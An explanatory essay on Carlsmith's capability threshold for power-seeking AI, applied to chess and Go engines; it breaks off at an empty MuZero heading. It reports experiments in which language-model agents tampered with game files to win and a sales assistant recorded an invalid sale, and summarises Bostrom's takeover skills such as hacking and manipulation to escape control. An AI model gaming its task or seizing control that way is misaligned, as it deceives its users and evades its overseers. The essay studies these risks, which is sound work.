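# Narrow superhuman AI systems and the threshold for catastrophic risk

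## The capability threshold and how existing systems can test it

A narrow AI system performs one task, or a small family of related tasks, and cannot transfer its skill to anything else. Chess programs are the best-known example. Others predict the shapes of proteins, play Go or poker, or place orders on financial markets. Some of these systems are superhuman, which means only that they perform their task better than the best humans do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that calculators already beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess. He reserved the deeper worries for machines with enough general intelligence to replace humans at everything. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes this passage at length.

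Later writing on AI risk often sets the same threshold. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for preventing the development of superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loosely defined term for a system about as able as a human at most mental tasks). It defines narrow AI separately, as AI that excels in its own domain but lacks general intelligence.

Superhuman performance is already common, and the machines that have it are not the ones people fear. The natural explanation is that they are too narrow, which can mean several things. A chess program is bad at everything except chess, has no model of anything off the board, and can output only moves and assessments of moves. Any of these limits might be what keeps it harmless. Comparing several kinds of narrow system helps to separate these limits, because the systems do not all have the same ones.

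A useful standard for the comparison comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith examines a six-step argument that humans could permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He put the chance that all six steps hold at about 5% in April 2021, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The first step is that it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with three properties:

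- Advanced capability: the system "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks", and these are tasks which, done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world".
- Agentic planning: the system makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, and it bases those plans on models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment.

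He calls a system with all three an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Examples include money, computing resources, influence and weapons.

His model for agentic planning is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The traveller uses a picture of how actions lead to outcomes, and picks the actions whose outcomes score well against some set of criteria. A system must work enough like this that an observer could predict its behaviour by supposing it runs an algorithm with these two parts, even if its actual algorithm is different. Neither a thermostat nor a ball rolling downhill meets this standard, although both tend towards a particular end state. But the objectives can be short-term, the planning can stop when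 a task ends, and the system need not maximise a mathematical quantity. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request is still not an agentic planner unless it produces the plan to promote some objective of its own.

Strategic awareness comes in degrees. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system's models would let it predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use those models when it plans, so unused knowledge about politics does not count. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which compares Carlsmith's premises with its own, has situational awareness as the corresponding precondition, meaning that some systems will know that they are AI and will be able to tell training from real use. The two ideas overlap, but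 a system could recognise a training exercise without understanding what it could gain from controlling a power grid.

Planning and strategic awareness are on the list because Carlsmith worries about systems that seek power as a means to something else. An AI system that does not seek power can still cause a great deal of harm, but he argues that the power it already has limits the harm, and that it will not work against the people trying to correct it. He compares such harm to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

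### The capability threshold in detail

Carlsmith's examples of tasks for the first condition are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and social persuasion or manipulation. Three details of the condition are important for judging real systems.

An advanced system may consist of many smaller systems interacting, so no single program has to be impressive, but the whole must come close to fully automating the task. Suppose a program proposes candidate drugs better than any chemist, while people choose the disease, make the compounds and run the trials. The program is superhuman at one step, but it has not automated scientific research, which is the task Carlsmith's wording applies the standard to.

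Carlsmith also intends the threshold as something close to a necessary condition for danger, not a sufficient one. He deliberately errs on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He has never heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and doubts that one exists. A harmless system that passes the threshold is therefore not a counterexample. A takeover by a system below the threshold would be one, but none has happened. Existing systems can still show whether the harmless ones are harmless because their skills grant no significant power, as the threshold implies, or for some other reason.

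Finally, the phrase "in today's world" means that the threshold changes over time. Carlsmith accepts that the link between skill and power can shift dramatically as society and technology change. For example, before electronic computers, armies and observatories employed people to calculate tables, and a machine that outdid them all would have given its owner a real advantage. Every phone can now do this, so it gives nobody an advantage. Carlsmith also points out that how much power a system gains from hacking depends on the cyber defences of its time, and that automated factories and vehicles would be easier for an AI system to take over than ones that need human workers. He refers to the researcher Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". A system can have great skill in absolute terms without having great power over others who have strong tools of their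 own.

This threshold is imprecise. Carlsmith does not say how much power is significant or how many of the tasks a system must master, and he tells readers who want a sharper definition to supply one. His own would be the level of automation at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thinks the danger could arise well before that point.

### Why not "AGI" or "superintelligence"

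One of Carlsmith's two complaints about the more familiar terms is that they are ambiguous. "Human-level AI" can mean a system that is in some generic sense as intelligent as a human, a system that can do anything an average human (or the best human) can do, or an economy in which machines outperform workers at nearly everything. "AGI" has the same ambiguity, and the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI also conflates the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. A system might perform many tasks but learn new ones slowly, or perform few but learn new ones quickly.

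He also objects that the terms are too demanding. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system could fall far short of that, and be bad at poetry and folding laundry, but still be good enough at hacking and persuasion that any attempt it made to seize power would deserve attention.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as superhuman ability across virtually all domains, which rules out AlphaGo (a Go program) and AlphaFold (a protein structure predictor) because each excels in a single domain. The definition is reasonable, but it excludes every narrow system, whatever its task. Under Carlsmith's threshold, a system that was superhuman at only one task could qualify if that task granted enough power, so deciding whether a narrow system qualifies requires examining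 its task.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel give another reason to judge AI systems task by task. They argue that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weight all those goals and environments to produce a single score. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same domain. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" systems, which far exceed humans in restricted applications and fall far below them elsewhere. If they are right, there may be no useful answer to whether a machine has reached human level overall, but we can still usefully ask whether it hacks better than the best human hackers.

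### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Bostrom picked out skills that matter for power before Carlsmith's report did. Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists them with the purpose each would serve. Carlsmith draws on the same discussion when he discusses how an AI system might gain power, and his list overlaps considerably with Bostrom's.

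| Bostrom's superpower | Use in a takeover | Nearest item among Carlsmith's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | None |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Business, military and political strategy |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control | Hacking |
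| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Scientific research, engineering |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to fund the takeover | None, though business strategy comes close |

The gap in the first row seems deliberate, and it is consistent with the rest of Carlsmith's argument. Bostrom's takeover story begins with an AI that improves itself until it sets off an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith puts less weight on self-improvement, and he notes that a system trying to extend its abilities might need computing resources, data and slow real-world experiments that it cannot easily get. He treats money as one of the things a power-seeking system might go after, and he does not list earning it as a separate skill.

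Bostrom and Carlsmith differ more on how strong a skill must be than on which skills they list. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Carlsmith asks that a system beat the best humans, and he is explicit that outperforming the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, does not imply outperforming organised groups of people with good technology. A machine somewhat better than any living hacker would meet Carlsmith's standard for hacking but fall far short of Bostrom's, since the world's security teams, working together with their own software, would still be much stronger. The difference makes sense because Bostrom is describing what would help an AI to win, while Carlsmith is describing when an attempt becomes worth taking seriously.

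Bostrom also raised the possibility that some narrow skills can produce others, which makes it harder to dismiss a system for being narrow. In the reading group's example, an AI with strong AI research skills might build itself the social skills it lacked. Skill at chess offers no comparable route, so two equally narrow systems can differ greatly in what their one skill might lead to.

A standing objection to this approach is that it moves too quickly from intelligence to power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that the reading group quotes, pointed out that the large growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom had likened the gap between a superintelligence and humans to that between a man and a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Carlsmith similarly concedes that chimpanzees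 are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. The objection is strong against any argument that treats ability as power by definition, but weaker against a threshold that names particular tasks, as long as someone checks that doing each task well brings power.

### Narrow and general systems

The most widely used scheme for classifying AI systems as narrow or general comes from *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It rates systems separately on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a comparison of English writing would include only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The table below gives the paper's levels with some of its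 examples.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini and similar models as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
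| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish (chess) | Not yet achieved |

In 2023, the table's narrow column had entries in every row, while its general column had an entry only in the first. General systems have since improved a great deal, and *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

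Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the placements are approximate, because they propose no standard test for assigning them. A 2026 follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, still finds that existing benchmarks miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Another weakness of the scheme is that it allows only two degrees of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make this criticism in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), as reported in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and propose five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks an agent can master. A finer scale matters for programs that learn several board games and for collections of narrow systems working together, because they do not fit clearly in either column.

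Morris and colleagues also connect their levels to risk. For narrow systems at every level of performance, they expect the risks to stem more from human actions, such as misuse, than from the system itself. They associate existential risk mainly with general systems at the two highest levels of performance, Exceptional and Superhuman. They treat autonomy separately, since designers decide how much freedom to give a system, but they expect fully autonomous AI to become workable only at those same two levels. Their account of danger therefore depends mostly on breadth. In Carlsmith's account, breadth matters only indirectly, because strategic awareness requires a broad model of the world and some of the tasks that grant power, such as political strategy, are themselves broad. Neither account would treat a chess program as dangerous, but they could differ on a system that did nothing but hack.

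### Terms for taking a system apart

Reinforcement learning, a term that comes up with almost every system, is training by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more. For a game, the reward can be as simple as one point for a win and nothing for a loss. The method can produce superhuman play without human examples, but the reward shapes behaviour only in the situations included in training.

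A world model is whatever inside a system lets it predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. Engineers may write it by hand, as with the rules of chess, or the system may learn it from data. Its scope can range from a Go board to a society. Scope is separate from accuracy, so a system can have a perfect model of a very small environment.

A system's action space is the set of outputs it can produce that affect anything outside it. A chess program playing white has twenty legal first moves. A trading program can place and cancel orders. A general agent plans and acts across many unrelated kinds of task. Today it is usually a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to software tools. It may be able to type any command into a computer, which gives it a far larger action space than the other two.

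### Five questions for every system

With these terms, Carlsmith's conditions turn into questions that someone can put to a particular machine.

1. What exactly is it superhuman at? The answer should name the task and the human competition, because a claim about one step of a task easily grows into a claim about the whole.
2. Does that skill grant power, and to whom? Carlsmith's wording leaves the recipient open. A skill may enrich the company that owns the system and leave the system with nothing it could use for purposes of its own.
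3. Does it plan? The standard is Carlsmith's: it has to choose actions for their predicted outcomes, in pursuit of an objective.
4. What does its world model cover? Strategic awareness needs a model that includes people, institutions and the system's own situation.
5. What can it act on?

The last question goes beyond Carlsmith's three conditions. He says that an agentic planner need not have any particular set of opportunities for action, and that a system that can only answer questions may still qualify. That seems right as a definition of an agent, but it leaves out part of what can make a given machine harmless. A system could fully understand the value of power and have no way to pursue it except by outputting chess moves.

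## Chess engines

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and an ordinary laptop can now run far stronger programs. Engines meet one of Carlsmith's conditions, agentic planning, about as clearly as any machine does, because they choose moves by working out what would happen next.

The two most relevant engines here are Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Stockfish, which is free and open-source, gets much of its strength from very fast search. Leela examines far fewer positions and relies on a much larger neural network.

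### How Stockfish chooses a move

Given a position, Stockfish works through these steps:

1. It lists the legal moves. A typical position in the middle of a game has about 35.
2. It tries each move on an internal board, lists the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. The result is a branching tree of possible continuations.
3. At the end of a branch it scores the position with a small neural network. If the position is in the middle of an exchange of pieces, it first follows the captures until things settle down.
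4. It carries the scores back up the tree on the assumption that each side will pick whatever is best for itself.
5. It repeats the search to a greater depth until its time runs out, then outputs the best move it has found.

The tree grows too fast for the engine to examine all of it, but alpha-beta pruning removes most of the work. Suppose the engine, playing White, finds that move A leaves it half a pawn ahead against Black's best reply. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines wins Black a rook. Black may have an even stronger reply, but B is already worse than A, so the engine drops it without looking further. The method is named after two bounds that the engine updates as it searches. Alpha is the score the engine can already guarantee itself elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the score the opponent can already limit it to. The engine abandons a branch once its score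 cannot fall between the two.

With b choices at each turn and a depth of d turns, a full search has to score b^d positions. Pruning reduces this to about 2 × b^(d/2) if the search tries the best moves first. For 35 choices and ten turns (five by each side), that cuts the number from 2.8 quadrillion positions to about 105 million. Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware. At that speed, the full search would take 64 days and the pruned one about a fifth of a second.

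Alpha-beta pruning gives the same result as a full search to the same depth. Stockfish also takes riskier shortcuts, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply, which can occasionally make it miss something.

The scoring network has to be small because the engine runs it so often. Stockfish 18 added inputs that encode which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 removed some of those as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers train the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong network from Leela, a rival engine, so Stockfish's judgement of a position comes largely from Leela. The rules of chess are written in ordinary program code, which gives Stockfish an exact world model, though only of chess.

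### Playing strength and the Elo scale

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, which turn a difference between two ratings into a prediction. If D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5.

The online forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish's rating as 3700 and the highest human rating ever as 2882. The reigning world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, was rated 2710 going into his title defence in late 2026, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026). Under the Elo formula, that 990-point gap gives him an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(990/400)), or about 0.0033 points per game, which is equivalent to drawing about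 one game in 150 and losing the rest.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines and the formula is least reliable for very large rating gaps. Some direct evidence also comes from a game in November 2020, in which the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after starting two pawns down.

Stockfish's developers report that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and version 19 up to 44 more. Under the Elo formula, a 46-point lead means an expected score of only about 57%, but version 18 won four times as many game pairs as it lost, where a pair is the same opening played twice with colours swapped. The two figures are compatible because strong engines draw so often that most pairs end level. The extra points make no practical difference to a human opponent, since Stockfish running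 on old, cheap hardware was already stronger than any human.

### Fortresses

Stockfish can still misjudge positions that a beginner would understand. In a fortress, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break despite its extra pieces. The forum post shows one in which White's rooks can move freely but achieve nothing, while Black shuffles the king back and forth. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as winning for White until its search is deep enough to reach the rule that ends a game as a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. According to the post, Leela does no better on such positions.

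A commenter under the post gives a plausible reason why the weakness has lasted. The developers accept a change only if it holds up in a large series of test games, and fortresses are so rare that code to detect them had not added enough strength to justify the complexity. The developers say version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better.

This is a small example of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. The post concludes that an AI system could defeat humanity without being better than people at everything. The comparison is sound for chess, but whether it extends to AI risk depends on whether opponents can exploit the gaps in a system's abilities. A human player can rarely steer a game into a fortress before Stockfish has won it, but people facing a hostile AI system would have far more freedom to choose where to fight.

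### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Leela follows the approach of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Given a position, Leela's network produces a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the game's result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses both outputs to decide which continuations to explore. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that developers train the network to predict which moves this search will favour. The network thus learns to reach in one step conclusions that the search took many steps to reach.

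The network plays very well even without the search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, put its rating at over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, whose scale differs from the official one. They investigated whether it plays this well by recognising patterns in the current position or has learned to consider future moves, which nobody programmed it to do.

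The network keeps separate internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move on the square where that move would land. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In each puzzle, Leela makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. The researchers mainly ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for example one with a piece removed, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original. If the network's choice of move changed, that choice had depended on information stored at that square.

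In one of the later layers, transplanting the square where the third move would land typically reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no obvious role in each puzzle, transplanting the most influential one had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

One component of the network often carries this information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the connection between those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million similar numbers, reduced the probability of the right move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. Zeroing all the other connections in the same component had much less effect. A simple program that read only the network's activations could name the third move 92% of the time. On a copy of the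 network with random settings, the same kind of program could name the move's landing square only 15% of the time.

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles in which Leela was split almost evenly between two good moves. Disrupting the network's processing of the follow-up move's square in one line often made it more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it were weighing both. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves of longer puzzles, though the seventh move's effect was weak. He acknowledges that his methods cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level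 Chess-Playing Transformer*, used a different method, breaking the network's computation into simpler parts, and also found that it works on several considerations in parallel.

The look-ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues extracted the move that each layer of the network would have played and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the network's final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally in these cases, but the later layers overrode it in favour of safer play, sometimes passing up a forced checkmate. When the researchers adjusted the network to counteract this bias towards safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

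Stockfish and the full Leela engine meet Carlsmith's second condition regardless of these results. The condition requires only that an observer could predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it plans, and both engines pass because their programmers gave them an explicit search. The experiments matter more for systems without such a search. They show that training for good results can produce some planning inside a network whose designers did not build it in, and that the network will not necessarily act on that planning.

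### Whether an engine wants to win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use the chess engine Stockfish in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to explain what they mean by an AI system having goals. Kraus (2025) summarizes their reasoning in a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky and Soares say an engine "wants" to win because it defends its pieces, sets traps, exploits openings and ends up winning, but they don't claim it has feelings. Any successful engine will protect its queen because that helps it win, so they argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things.

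The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* disputes this description. Its author accepts that an engine optimises for winning when one looks only at legal chess moves, but points to all the things that something trying to win would do and an engine does not:

- It does not object when the opponent makes an illegal move, or make illegal moves of its own.
- It does not try to frustrate human opponents or bait weak ones into mistakes.
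- It does not look for more games to win.

The author argues that many different objectives would produce the same chess moves, and that only a few of them would look like "trying to win" outside chess. Training on chess does not favor those few, since any capacity a system devoted to the outside world would be wasted.

Stockfish checks for repeated positions, and Leela's original network takes earlier positions as input, contrary to the claim that an engine does not know that successive positions belong to the same game. The point about baiting is stronger. Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so its traps are strong moves, and nothing in its search favors a bad move that only a beginner would fall for.

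A MIRI employee who worked on *The Problem*, the essay the post criticises, replied that the chess example is meant only to show that machines can beat people at a cognitive task and can pursue one goal steadily through a long game. The employee had never heard anyone claim that a chess engine would become dangerous with enough optimisation. Engines are safe because their action space is very small, even if they pursue goals. Someone could list every output an engine can produce and confirm in advance that none is harmful, but nobody can do that for a general system.

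The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of possible outputs. A language model trained to play chess could produce almost any text, but the author expects that it would not acquire a desire to win that showed up in its other behaviour. Another commenter emphasised the world model, noting that the Go program AlphaGo represents only the board and the available moves.

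Much of this is a disagreement about the word "goal". The author reserves it for an objective that gives a simple description of what a system does everywhere, while the MIRI employee also uses it for an objective that a system pursues within its own domain. They agree about what Stockfish will do. Their substantive disagreement is over why it does nothing worse, and they offer three possible explanations: a small action space, narrow training and a world model that covers only the board. An engine has all three limits at once, so studying engines alone cannot separate their effects.

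The sub-goals that Yudkowsky and Soares describe are nevertheless real. No programmer has to tell Stockfish to keep its queen. Its network gives low scores to most positions in which it has lost the queen for nothing, because they tend to lose, so the search avoids them. If the search finds a forced checkmate that begins with a queen sacrifice, Stockfish makes the sacrifice, as it should if the queen is valued only as a means to winning. Leela's network is less consistent when it plays without search. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found that a sacrifice was required in 57% of those where the network discarded a correct solution, compared with 26% of those it solved. Safe play usually helps to win, and the network seems to have learned it partly as a habit that persists even when it doesn't help.

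This behavior is confined to the game. More computing power would improve Stockfish's play, but nothing in its search represents computing power, so it never plans to get more. It does not protect itself either. When Stockfish 19 receives an invalid position, it prints an error message and shuts itself down. Being switched off would prevent an engine from winning, but its search tree includes only events in the game, such as checkmate, so it does not plan to avoid shutdown.

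### The same task given to a language model

One way to test these explanations is to give the same task to a different kind of system. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave language-model agents access to a computer and told them to beat a chess engine. Some of them tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites the experiment as an early demonstration of specification gaming in a toy setting. The paper defines specification gaming as behaviour that scores well on the measure in use but that the developers or users did not intend.

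In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) ran a related test with tic-tac-toe. He described to three language models a game in which the opponent already threatened to complete two lines at once, so no legal move could prevent a loss. He also listed the game's files and told the models they could edit them. The files did not exist, and the test recorded only the actions each model proposed. OpenAI's o3-mini chose to alter the files in 37.1% of trials, DeepSeek's R1 in 27.5% and OpenAI's o1 in 17.5%.

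Those averages hide how much depended on the instructions:

| Instruction to the model | Trials in which it chose to tamper |
|---|---|
| None beyond the description of the game | 0% for all three models |
| Its aim is to win | 0% for two models, 6% for o3-mini |
| It will do anything to succeed | 28% to 62% |
| It always finds a creative way to win, even when the game looks hopeless | 63% to 81% |
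| It never considers a move that would lead to losing | 0% to 3%, but it quit the game in 51% to 66% |

Malmqvist acknowledges that listing file editing among the options may have suggested the idea to the models, and that he had no human players for comparison. A person who had just read that they always find a creative way to win might well have proposed the same thing. The results do not show that the models have a standing desire to win at tic-tac-toe, and to that extent they support the chess-bot post. But once an instruction supplied the objective strongly enough, the models also looked for ways to win outside the game, which Stockfish does not do however badly it is losing.

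Later work gives some evidence that training in one domain can affect behaviour in others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, none of them chess. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, mainly mathematics and programming. The trained versions gamed their tasks between 32% and 170% more often. The increase was largest in programming tasks but averaged 43% in the others. Some of the models had also had broader training, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of training on reasoning problems. It still suggests that habits learned on one kind of problem can carry over to another in a system that already has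 a broad model of the world.

The language models in these experiments were dangerous because their world models included the files and programs around the game, and their outputs could refer to them. A chess engine has neither feature. Skill at the game does not explain the danger, since tic-tac-toe requires almost none and an agent that could outplay a chess engine would have no need to tamper with it. In Malmqvist's test the outputs could not change anything, so the broader world model was enough to produce the plan. The language model would have needed a real action space only to carry it out. Giving a chess engine a larger action space without a broader world model would do little, because Stockfish connected to a command line would still output only chess moves.

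### The five questions applied to engines

1. What is it superhuman at? Winning games of chess against any human opponent. This is the whole task, with no step left for people to do, although a person may still judge an occasional fortress better.
2. Does the skill grant power, and to whom? Very little, to anyone. Chess can bring prize money and fame, but tournaments do not allow players to consult engines. Anyone can download Stockfish for nothing, so honest players who prepare with it gain no advantage over others who do the same.
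3. Does it plan? Yes. It compares the predicted outcomes of its moves and picks the one that scores best, which is what Carlsmith's condition requires.
4. What does its world model cover? The pieces, the rules and the moves open to both sides. Even the opponent appears only as a source of replies.
5. What can it act on? It can output a legal move and an assessment of the position, and it needs a person or another program to make the move.

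## Go programs and planning with a learned model

Stockfish plans with rules that its programmers wrote. Google DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs that needed less and less human help of this kind, from the Go program AlphaGo to MuZero in 2019. MuZero learns its own model of a game and plans inside it, so it can help show whether a planner is harmless only because people wrote its world model.

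In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. At Stockfish's top speed, a well-ordered alpha-beta search ten turns deep takes about a fifth of a second in chess, but by the same formula it would take more than an hour in Go. Go positions are also hard to score, because counting stones is a much poorer guide to who is winning than counting pieces is in chess.

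### AlphaGo's two networks

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo dealt with both problems.

AlphaGo's policy network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, which lets the search concentrate on a few of them. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a strong human had played, and it was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. A copy of the network then improved through reinforcement learning by playing against earlier versions of itself. Without search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

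The value network predicts the winner from a given position, so the search can stop long before the game ends. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same winner. To fix this, the team generated 30 million positions through self-play, each from a different game.

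### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo combines the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one position at a time. Each pass through the tree is called a simulation and has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree, at each point taking the move with the highest selection score.
2. When it reaches a position at the edge of the tree, it uses the policy network to assign a probability to each possible next move.
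3. It evaluates that position. AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of a very fast, crude playout to the end of the game.
4. It goes back up the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every move it followed.

After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often. The selection score has to balance moves that look good so far against moves the search has hardly tried. MuZero's version is

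score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value of the simulations that went through the move (0 for a certain loss, 1 for a certain win), P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and T is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position. The multiplier c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly, reaching only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

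Suppose the search has run 100 simulations on a position with three plausible moves:

| Move | P | Q | N | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 80 | 0.093 | 0.643 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 16 | 0.221 | 0.621 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.251 | 0.671 |

The next simulation explores C because four visits are too few to rule it out, even though A has a better average and the policy network assigns A a much higher probability. If the simulation returns a poor value of 0.30, C's average falls to 0.396 and its bonus to 0.210, giving a score of 0.606, and the search goes back to A. If it returns a high value, C receives more visits and may eventually overtake A.

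The stronger, self-trained policy network was worse at guiding this search than the one that imitated humans. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

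### Learning without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It began by playing random moves and used a single network to produce both move probabilities and a value for each position. A search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network would choose by itself, so the team trained the network to predict the search's choices and the game's eventual winner. The improved network then made the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeated.

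After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing the move it assigned the highest probability, was rated 3,055. With a gap of that size, the full program would win practically every game against the network alone. Much of the program's skill therefore comes from planning during play.

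AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. The program mastered ladders only late in its training, well after it had learned subtler ideas.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The resulting program, AlphaZero, was given only the rules of each game. In a 100-game match against the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

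The word "general" in the title describes the training method. The team used one algorithm to train a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of three games, and each resulting system was narrow. Aske Plaat points out in his textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero therefore illustrates the distinction Carlsmith wanted to preserve between the ability to learn tasks and the ability to perform them.

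### What MuZero added

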